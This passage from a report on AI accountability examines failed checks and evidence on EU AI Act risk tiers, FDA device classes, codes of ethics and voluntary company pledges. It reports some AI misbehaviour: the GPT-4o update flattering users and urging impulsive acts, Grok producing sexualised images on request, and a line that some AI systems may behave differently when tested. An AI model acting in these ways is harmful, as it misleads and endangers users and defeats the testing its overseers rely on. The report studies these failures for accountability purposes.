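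Smart Check is also an example of a check that worked. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, although the project manager wanted about another year to improve the model and the city had already spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. His decision confined the harm to people wrongly flagged during a short trial. In terms of the five steps, the pilot detected the problem, and an official with the power to stop the system learned of it and acted.

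It is less clear whether discrimination fell. Caseworkers took over again, and the city's analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. But the model had increased the number of investigations without improving how they were chosen, so dropping it probably spared some people a needless investigation. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, argued that officials should have considered whether to use past data to judge citizens at all before asking how to do it fairly.

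The applicants Smart Check assessed in use differed from those in its tests. Some AI systems may also behave differently during testing than in ordinary use.

### Harm builds up over time, with particular users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

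OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing a model update. Staff tested the model on standard questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding. They also ran safety tests, which mainly covered malicious use but included topics such as suicide. In-house experts talked to the model at length, and a small number of ordinary users tried it. The standard questions and the user trial gave good results. Some of the experts said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company released the update because the trial users liked it.

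The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so the signal probably pushed the model towards agreeing with them. The trial also counted such ratings, so if flattery won more approval, the trial would have recorded the fault as an improvement.

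OpenAI had less excuse than Amsterdam. Its published rules for the model's behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk, its experts had noticed something wrong, and it could have tested for sycophancy. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the user figures look good.

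The extent of the harm from the update is unknown. OpenAI's account mentions risks to mental health and the risk of emotional over-reliance, but it does not identify anyone who was hurt. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If all of them had used the update and it had seriously affected one in 100,000, it would have affected 5,000 people. A trial with a few thousand users would probably have included none of those people.

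*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces another explanation from the company, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This is a harder problem than a missing test because someone may enjoy a chatbot's support on the first day and depend on it three months later, without any single answer looking dangerous.

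Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that most audits are badly suited to finding such harm. Auditors typically send prompts to a chatbot that has no memory of earlier conversations. But many chatbots now adapt to each user, so the version a person talks to after months of use may behave differently from the one the auditors tested, however many new chats they opened.

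Cha identifies two further assumptions. Auditors often compare broad groups, such as men and women, though two people in the same group may react very differently to the same answer. They also treat harm as fixed, though a user might welcome recipes from her own culture at first and later find them stereotyped. Cha objects to having a chatbot learn what each person finds harmful, because the people it harms most often would have to do the most explaining and give up the most private information.

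Cha argues this point rather than testing it experimentally, and the argument covers harms that users can recognise and report. Someone drawn into a delusion by a chatbot may not report anything. The GPT-4o case supports Cha only in part, because experts sensed some of the sycophancy before release. OpenAI also said that memory of past chats had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. A one-off audit can therefore catch some sycophancy if someone thinks to look for it, but it can't measure how a lonely user is affected by a chatbot that agrees with them for a year.

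### Each part passes but the whole fails

OpenAI believes that several changes in the April update may together have made the model sycophantic, though each had looked beneficial alone. The same can happen when companies combine separate products. Suppose a hospital uses one language model to summarise patients' records and a second model to predict from the summaries which patients are in danger. The summaries include everything important 95% of the time, and the second model is right 95% of the time when the summary is complete. If the second model is always wrong when something is missing, the combination is right only about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). Each product would meet a 95% standard, but the hospital's error rate would be nearly twice what either maker reported.

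Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed research on audits that look for such problems. Out of 4,259 documents they found 58 that examined how the parts of an AI system work together. The authors distinguish three places where faults can arise:

- **Inside one system.** A hospital's records might reach a diagnostic model in the wrong format and distort its results.
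- **Between a system and the people around it.** Doctors might misread the software's advice or follow it too readily.
- **Between two AI systems.** One model's mistake might become the other's input, as in the hospital example.

Their main example of such a failure is the Boeing 737 MAX 8. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had changed the plane's flight-control software without adequately reviewing how it would work with the rest of the aircraft, and had not trained pilots to deal with the errors it could cause. Regulators had certified the plane, and they grounded it worldwide after the second crash. The software was not AI, but the case shows why testing a program in isolation is not enough when its safety depends on other equipment and on people.

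The example also shows that audits can't guarantee safety. Aviation already required the whole-system checks that Davis and colleagues want for AI, and the planes still crashed. Davis and colleagues reply that such accidents are rare in aviation, where auditors are independent, follow set standards and test for faults in the system as a whole.

AI audits seldom meet those conditions. About two-thirds of the 58 documents proposed or outlined a method instead of applying an existing one. Only about 10% assessed whether the connections between parts were compatible, and 7% assessed whether anyone had clear authority to oversee the result. Some auditors treated an audit of one part as an audit of the whole system. One paper was presented as an audit of systems for diagnosing skin cancer but measured only the accuracy of the models, which shows little about what happens when a doctor uses them.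 The review doesn't show how often such gaps hurt patients, because it examined audit methods and didn't count injuries. Its search ended in November 2024.

A large part of the problem is that auditors often can't examine the whole system. Nearly three-quarters of the documents described internal audits, but only about a quarter discussed involving outside suppliers. A hospital that builds a tool on another company's model can test the tool, but it usually can't inspect the model. The model's maker can test the model thoroughly but can't foresee every product built on it. Both could audit their own part well while nobody tests the combined system that patients encounter.

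## Do risk tiers identify the systems that cause harm?

The failed checks described so far involved systems that somebody had chosen to examine. Under the EU AI Act, a system's risk tier largely determines whether anyone has to examine it. The tiers work only if lawmakers define them to match the danger and companies place their products in the right tier.

### How the AI Act sorts a system

A company works through five questions.

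1. **Does the Act apply?** It covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, so a filter that only follows fixed rules usually falls outside. Foreign companies must comply if they sell in the EU or if people there use their system's output. The Act leaves out systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, however dangerous they are.
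2. **Is the use banned?** Article 5 now bans nine practices, which the European Commission's *AI Act* lists. They include social scoring and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet.
3. **Is it part of a regulated product?** Under Article 6, AI is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that must pass an outside check under any of about 20 EU product laws. Many medical devices fall into this group.
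4. **Is the use on the list?** An annex to the Act, Annex III, lists high-risk uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk because it only does a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, looks for patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. The exemption never applies to profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things like someone's behaviour or performance at work.
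5. **Does it talk to people or generate content?** If so, Article 50 requires openness about the use of AI. This duty can apply on top of the high-risk ones.

The table applies these questions to a tool that ranks job applicants' CVs and to a companion chatbot, which its maker sells as a friend to talk to.

| Question | CV-ranking tool | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Act apply? | Yes, if it does more than follow fixed rules | Yes |
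| Is the use banned? | No | Only if it manipulates or exploits users in a way likely to cause significant harm |
| Is it part of a regulated product? | No | Not unless its maker sells it as, say, a medical device |
| Is the use on the list? | Yes, under employment, and no exemption applies | Not unless it reads emotions from a face or voice |
| Does Article 50 apply? | Only if it also talks to applicants or generates content | Yes |
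| Result | High risk | Limited risk |

Very similar tools can fall into different tiers, as examples accompanying the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) show. A tool that ranks CVs is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it. So is a tool that searches job sites for people who meet a recruiter's criteria and draws up a shortlist. But a tool that organises the information in CVs into a database for recruiters to search is exempt, although a recruiter who searches it for ten years' experience may get much the same shortlist. The Commission itself seems to have made a mistake in this example, because it calls the tool's work a narrow procedural task but cites the exemption for preparatory tasks.

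The chatbot's tier depends on details that may matter little to a lonely user. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. A chatbot that detects distress in someone's voice may therefore be high-risk, while one that detects it in typed messages is not. If the maker advertised the chatbot as a treatment for depression, it would probably count as a medical device and could be high-risk for that reason. If the maker sells it as a friend, the main duties are to make sure users know they are talking to a machine and to mark its output as artificial.

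Article 5 would ban the same chatbot if it exploited users' age, disability or poverty in a way that distorted their behaviour and was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. No tier between that ban and the duty of openness requires anything like a test of how months of use affect a teenager. The Act also regulates the large general-purpose models that many chatbots run on, but it classifies them by their capabilities rather than by how people use them.

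The EU's tiers treat chatbots like Character.AI's lightly, but such products may contribute to serious harm. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after months of conversations with its chatbots. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot was to blame.

### The provider usually decides

Providers classify their own systems, and national authorities supervise. A system's tier depends on its intended purpose, which authorities judge from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk tier if its marketing promotes those uses. According to the European Commission, a general tool sold as suitable for nearly everything counts as intended for high-risk uses.

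Customers can also change a system's tier. If an employer sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, a use its maker never intended, the employer may take on the provider's duties, including the strict ones. Many employers probably don't know this.

The provider of a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, check its data for bias, keep technical records and test it against thresholds set in advance. For most uses on the list, the provider then certifies its own compliance without an outside body.

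A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption must document why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which exemption applies and why the system does no profiling, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains. It must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the law firm Cooley reports that Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, kept a simplified version. This is better than New York's law, under which an employer that decides its software isn't covered leaves no record. But the EU doesn't require a company to register a product if the company concludes it is not a listed use at all.

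Providers have good reason to prefer a lower tier. A study for the Commission estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year on compliance for one high-risk product. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose a way of measuring risk that puts their system in a lower tier. Suppose a hiring tool screens a million qualified applicants a year and wrongly rejects one in 1,000. Its maker could make the risk look negligible by reporting a 0.1% chance of harm to each applicant instead of 1,000 wrongful rejections a year. National authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but only if they discover the misclassification.

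### How reliably people classify systems

An honest company may also get the tier wrong. For *Self-Service or Not*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) built an online questionnaire that led people through the Act's rules, and 78 employees of one global company tried it. All three researchers work for Siemens, which sells industrial AI, so they know the practical problems but also have an interest in simpler rules.

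Eleven of the employees classified real projects while the researchers watched, including software that looks for fights in live video from trains. The participants struggled with basic terms, including "AI system" and "safety component". Some answered the question about banned practices by considering how someone might misuse their product instead of its intended use, which often led them to put it in the wrong tier. Only half of those who answered a later survey felt confident classifying a system with the questionnaire alone.

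The other 67 participants worked unobserved. Twenty-one reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of these named the question about whether EU product law requires an outside check. Answering it may require detailed knowledge of about 20 other laws. Schnitzer and colleagues found that participants often opened the definitions and worked examples, while only 9% clicked for an expert's contact details. The researchers saw several misclassifications, which show where people go wrong, but they published no error rate.

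Two German studies tried to classify products from the outside. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) sorted 106 systems under the drafts lawmakers were then negotiating. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk and could not classify the other 40%, so the true high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. appliedAI helps companies adopt AI and used the results to ask for clearer rules. Lawmakers later changed the criteria, so these figures are weak evidence of how the final Act would classify the systems.

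The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets* applied the final Act to 628 German start-ups. A language model collected descriptions of 2,451 uses of AI from the web, and five models voted on the tier of each. Two people then reviewed the results. They could not classify 69 of the start-ups (11%). Of the remaining 559, they put 25.4% in the high-risk tier, 26.3% in the tier with transparency duties and 48.3% in the lowest. They found no banned products.

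The Commission forecast that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, which the institute concluded was too low for German start-ups. But the institute classified each start-up by its riskiest use of AI, and the average start-up had about four uses. If 7% of uses were high-risk and they were spread at random, about 25% of start-ups with four uses would have at least one high-risk use (1 − 0.93⁴). The institute's result is therefore compatible with the forecast. The real share of high-risk uses is probably above 7%, because a start-up's products tend to resemble each other, but the institute gives the shares only by company.

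The study's method could have made the high-risk figure too high or too low. The reviewers ignored the Article 6(3) exemptions, which would move some systems to a lower tier. They also saw the models' answers before deciding. The models had put 197 start-ups in the high-risk tier, and the reviewers removed 55 and added none. The models may have tended to label doubtful cases high-risk, or the reviewers may have looked less hard for high-risk products the models had missed. The Bavarian government, which wants to help local companies comply, paid for the study, and the institute used it to argue for delaying the Act's duties.

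The start-ups that nobody could classify are perhaps the most revealing result. One sold software that predicted how batteries would behave, and the software's risk tier depended on whether a customer used it for safety. The appliedAI Institute for Europe notes that software for predicting when factory machines need repair may be low-risk, while the same method could be high-risk on wind turbines. Because the tier depends on the use, outsiders often can't check a company's classification without knowing how customers use its product.

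None of these studies tests whether systems classified as high-risk cause more harm than other systems. That would require matching recorded harms to the risk tiers of the systems that caused them.

### Most high-risk duties have not started

The strict duties for listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July and postponed them. Cooley gives the old and new dates.

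| Rule | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI-made intimate images | None | 2 December 2026 |

The main official reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act's requirements are broad, and the standards turn them into specific tests a company can pass. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on how companies manage quality. The Commission was also late with its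 guidelines on classification, which the Act required it to publish by 2 February 2026. It released a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July.

As of 2026, the Act's central tier therefore has no track record to show whether it prevents harms such as biased hiring. Companies may have improved their systems in preparation, but the delay reduced the pressure on them to do so.

The delay will affect some products well beyond 2027. Cooley explains that if a vendor lawfully puts a model of a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't materially change. A vendor could therefore rush out a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and keep it exempt by avoiding major changes. Many AI products change too often to stay exempt for long, but the rule gives companies a reason to put off redesigning a flawed system.

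The amendment also narrowed the high-risk tier. AI that only adds convenience or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Most of the high-risk duties no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, which the EU will regulate through its machinery law instead. This spares companies two overlapping sets of rules, but how well it protects factory workers depends on requirements the Commission has yet to add to the machinery law.

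### The list missed AI-made intimate images

Lawmakers wrote the original list of banned and high-risk uses between 2021 and 2024, when the harmful use of AI to make fake nudes was already well known. In June 2019 an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. He withdrew it within days of the first press reports, but imitations spread. In September 2023 more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that fake nudes of them, made with such an app, were circulating among local teenagers.

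The AI Act came into force in August 2024 without banning these apps or listing them as high-risk. They fell under Article 50 because they generate artificial images. Their makers would eventually have had to mark the pictures as AI-made, but a label does little to help a girl whose classmates are sharing a picture of her.

The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 to amend the Act did not include a ban either. Weeks later, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and the results appeared publicly on the site. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. X restricted the feature in January 2026, and on 26 January the Commission opened an investigation of X under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Parliament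 and the Council then added a ban to the amendment and reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the Grok scandal and more than seven years after DeepNude.

The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows two ways a provider can break the ban. The provider can offer a system intended for making such material, or a general system that lacks reasonable safeguards and that people can foreseeably use to make it without much technical work. The second matters most for products like Grok, which their makers sell for other purposes.

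The ban still has gaps. Many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear and might not count as showing intimate parts. The Act also exempts personal, non-professional use, so it does not cover a schoolboy who uses an app on a classmate's photograph. That case is left to criminal law, and a 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make sharing such pictures a crime. The ban is days old, so there is no evidence yet on whether it works.

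The Commission could not have fixed this alone, even if it had acted faster. It can add high-risk uses to the list without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the new uses are at least as risky as those already listed. Fake nudes and companion chatbots sold for friendship fit none of these areas. New bans also require an amendment to the Act. The tiers are therefore easiest to update for harms similar to those lawmakers had already considered.

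### What American medical-device classes show

The United States has sorted medical devices by risk since 1976, so its system has a much longer record than the AI Act. Class I covers simple items such as bandages, and most can go on sale without review. Class III covers devices such as pacemakers, which usually need clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Most AI devices, including software that analyses scans, are in Class II. Their makers generally show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, a route called 510(k) that often involves no clinical trial.

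In August 2025 researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale published a study of AI device recalls in *JAMA Health Forum*. The FDA had authorised 950 AI devices by November 2024, and 60 of them (about 6%) had been recalled, a total of 182 times. About 60% of the recalls involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% came within a year of authorisation, which suggests the reviews before sale missed problems that soon appeared in use. The recalled devices often had no published clinical validation.

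Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm, because a recall may be a software update that fixes a fault before anyone is hurt, and a careful company may issue more of them. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. The researchers suspected that investors had pressed these companies to launch quickly, but large companies may also sell more units and track faults better. The study did not compare the classes, so it can't show whether riskier classes had more recalls.

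Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen did compare them in an older study of 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009. In each recall, the FDA had judged that the fault could cause serious injury or death. In 80 of the recalls (71%), the device had come through the 510(k) route, and in 21 (19%) it had gone through the full approval required for most Class III devices.

Most dangerous devices can come through the 510(k) route even when regulators sort devices correctly by risk, because far more devices use that route than full approval. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 devices go through full approval and 20,000 through 510(k), and that 2% of the first group and 0.4% of the second prove dangerous. Devices in the full-approval group are then five times as likely to be dangerous, but that group contains only 20 dangerous devices, while the 510(k) group contains 80.

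The same could easily happen with AI. A chatbot may be much less likely to harm any one user than a hiring tool is to harm an applicant, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Tiers based on the risk to each person can reflect that risk accurately even if most of the total harm comes from systems in the lower tiers.

Researchers could discover this about medical devices because the FDA publishes recalls of devices in every class. The AI Act will produce less information because its duty to report serious incidents falls mainly on providers of high-risk systems. The maker of a companion chatbot, for example, will often have no duty to report that a user came to harm. European authorities may receive the fewest reports about the products that lawmakers wrongly presumed to be safe.

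### The case for tiers

Supporters of risk tiers argue that they concentrate effort where it matters most. The German start-up study partly supports this, since about half the companies had no specific duties under the Act and a quarter had strict ones. The high-risk companies clustered in health, transport and human resources, where a mistake can injure someone or leave them without a job.

The list would also cover several of the harmful systems described earlier. It includes hiring software like pymetrics', systems that evaluate employees, like the one Houston used on teachers, and systems that decide who gets welfare benefits. It does not include OpenAI's flattering chatbot. The list is fairly good at covering AI that organisations use to make decisions about people, but bad at covering products that people use themselves. These examples are a weak test of lawmakers' foresight, though,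 because they already knew about biased hiring software and the Dutch benefits scandal when they negotiated the Act.

A second defence is that lawmakers can correct the tiers. The Act requires the Commission to review the high-risk list every year. In 2026, an amendment banned nudifying apps 11 months after the scandal, which is quick for EU legislation. But the same amendment postponed the strict duties for hiring tools by 16 months. Victims and companies can both lobby for changes, and companies usually have more money to do it.

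Tiers may also deter companies from launching dangerous products. One employer in the New York study stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs there because of the city's law. The evidence from Europe is much weaker. The appliedAI Institute for Europe found no banned products among German start-ups, but a company is unlikely to advertise one on its website, and there may have been none before the Act either. High-risk start-ups had raised about €7.2 million on average, compared with about €5.7 million for low-risk ones, so investors did not appear to be avoiding them. But these figures date from July 2024, before the Act came into force. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to know which products companies considered and then dropped, and companies rarely publish that.

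## Do published principles change what companies do?

Under the EU's risk tiers, makers of companion chatbots and many other products have few specific duties, so they set most of the limits on those products themselves. Published principles could affect a company's conduct in three ways. An engineer who has read them might make a different choice. Managers might turn them into procedures, such as a test every model must pass before release. Outsiders might treat them as promises and penalize the company for breaking them. Mittelstadt, who doubted that principles could work without professional duties and penalties, would presumably expect the third to be the most effective.

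### Individual decisions

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. The code asks members to avoid harm, be honest and respect privacy, among other things. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects decisions. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it. They told the rest only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

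Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios by choosing between two actions or saying they were unsure. In one, a developer could copy work data to a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any scenario.

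This result doesn't prove that the code has no effect. Only 5 of the 49 professionals who saw the code would have copied the data, compared with 6 of the 56 who didn't see it, so there was little bad behaviour for the code to prevent. The groups were also small. By a rough calculation, the code would have had to change the answers of about 26 in every 100 professionals for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect in a given scenario. In another scenario, about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose one option, compared with 50% of the rest. With 11 scenarios, a gap that wide would appear at least once about a quarter of the time by chance, so McNamara and colleagues were right not to count it, but they could have missed a real effect of that size.

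The study also compared two groups that had both heard that ethics mattered to their employer, so it tested whether the code adds anything to a general appeal to behave well. The decisions were imaginary and lacked the pressures of real work. Deadlines and a boss might lead a developer to ignore a code, or might make the code useful as a reason to refuse an order, and a questionnaire that people fill in alone can't measure either effect.

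In a newer experiment, *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) showed a multimedia version of the 2018 code to some of 225 IT students and professionals. They also found no measurable effect on participants' answers, and suggest that more active training might work better than just showing people a code. Results from other fields are mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

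News stories may influence people's decisions more than codes of ethics do. Nineteen of the students in McNamara's study recognised the Volkswagen case, and none of them said they would have built the cheating software, while some of the other students said they would. But the researchers did not randomly assign which students knew the story, and students who follow the news may differ from the others in other ways.

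The best evidence from actual programming comes from Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, who studied about 400 machine-learning engineers. Most were on a university training course, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's mathematical ability from the kind of information found on a job application. The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

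- The first group got training data from an unrepresentative sample of people.
- The second got better data without that flaw.
- The third got the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth got the flawed data, the reminder and a short, plain guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples.

The reminder, which is the closest of these to a published principle, made predictions more accurate, mainly by making the errors less scattered. It did little to reduce the systematic errors that make a program biased. The guide worked for engineers who understood it, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. Flawed data caused most of the bias. This suggests that a company can do more for fairness by paying for better data, a decision engineers usually can't make alone, than by telling its engineers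 to be fair.

### Company procedures

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 about people who build AI at companies. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has a lot at stake in how the industry's responsible-AI work is perceived.

Studies of AI developers have found real progress. In the early studies, many developers had never tested a system for bias, and those who had were often acting on their own initiative or reacting to a scandal. One organisation told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. Studies published since 2023 more often describe specialised jobs, regular fairness tests, and internal databases of model failures that users have reported. Some managers now judge employees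 partly on how well they document a model's performance.

Published principles deserve some credit for making practitioners aware of responsible AI. American and British practitioners often said they first realised it mattered when their company issued a policy on it, and Australians cited their government's voluntary AI ethics principles. But awareness was consistently higher in continental Europe, where practitioners mostly credited the EU's data protection law. Staff who wanted money or time for responsible-AI work often won support by warning managers about legal risk.

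The obstacles were at least as widespread. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Responsible-AI teams were understaffed and had to fit their tests into the product teams' schedules, so some checked for bias only superficially. More than 120 studies also found that the people responsible for the work lacked the necessary expertise. In one, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. More than 100 studies found that guidelines and tools were too abstract to apply to a particular product.

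Most of this evidence is what employees told researchers. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Employees who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care more about it than their colleagues do, so their accounts could exaggerate the progress. They could also exaggerate the obstacles, because people who care about a subject tend to think it gets too little money. A company can also test its products more often without making them safer, so Deng and colleagues can't show how much harm the new procedures prevented.

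Developers who use AI coding agents give them standing instructions in configuration files. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026) studied 40,079 of these files and found ethics-related statements in 39.4%, mostly about accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability. However, the statements mainly concerned the people developing and maintaining the software, while public principles aim to protect users and society. For example, an instruction to record every change helps the next programmer but does little for an applicant whom the program wrongly rejects.

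*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, has the broadest data on company procedures. It covers 2,972 mostly large companies worldwide. The table shows the share that disclosed each practice.

| Practice | Share of companies disclosing it |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource dedicated to governing AI | 31% |
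| Any assessment of AI's impact | 28% |
| Ability to trace a system's ethical effects to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| Adherence to a named governance framework | 13% |
| A policy ensuring that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |

According to the online announcement of UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in practice*, one in ten companies named a governance framework. Of those, 53% named the EU AI Act, which is a law, so even this small share does not reflect voluntary principles alone.

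These figures measure what companies disclose. A language model searched each company's public documents and recorded only explicit statements, analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct their entries. A bank that keeps a register of its models but never mentions it publicly would count the same as a bank with no register. Companies have good reasons to publicize a strategy and few to publicize a register, so the actual gap between the two is probably smaller than the figures suggest. Still, the gap would have to be much smaller for most companies with a strategy to have the basic means of carrying it out.

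Principles can't influence employees' decisions if employees have never seen them. *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) reports that, in an earlier sample of 1,000 companies, 71% of those with an AI strategy included principles such as safety or ethics, but only 41% made their AI policies accessible to employees or required staff to acknowledge them.

### Promises to the White House

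In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who steals the weights can run a copy of the model without the maker's safeguards.

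Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point for a question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the others.

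The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Half the companies also scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is harder to excuse, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments, because only one of the eight, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may also have good reason to keep its security measures for model weights private. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points in this area, so companies can evidently disclose something about these measures without making the weights easier to steal.

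Other scores were too generous. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-made sound and pictures, but half the companies made no models that produce them and received the points automatically. Without those points, the overall average would fall to about 50%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did other things that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

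The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. All 16 earned the point for reporting what their models could do, but they already had commercial reasons to do that. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for the eight that joined that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better. They recommend more precise promises and public reports on what each company did to keep them. This still matters because the White House accord of September 2026 again relies on voluntary commitments.

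A promise is also hard to enforce if nobody is answerable for it. George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) reports that none of the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok identified on their websites who was accountable for harm their chatbots caused. The researchers also found that responsible-AI terms made up 0.004% of the words in three of the companies' technical documents. That is much weaker evidence, because a document can describe months of safety testing without using those terms.

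### Google's weapons pledge

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. It promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The promise affected at least one big decision. That October, Google declined to bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive.

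On 4 February 2025 Google dropped from its AI principles the list of uses it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They argued that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

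Human Rights Watch said the change showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, said Google would now probably work on technology that can kill people. Under the old wording, critics had a fairly clear test: whether a product was a weapon. Google now weighs benefits against risks, and outsiders will find it much harder to show that it has weighed them wrongly.

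### Anthropic's promise to pause

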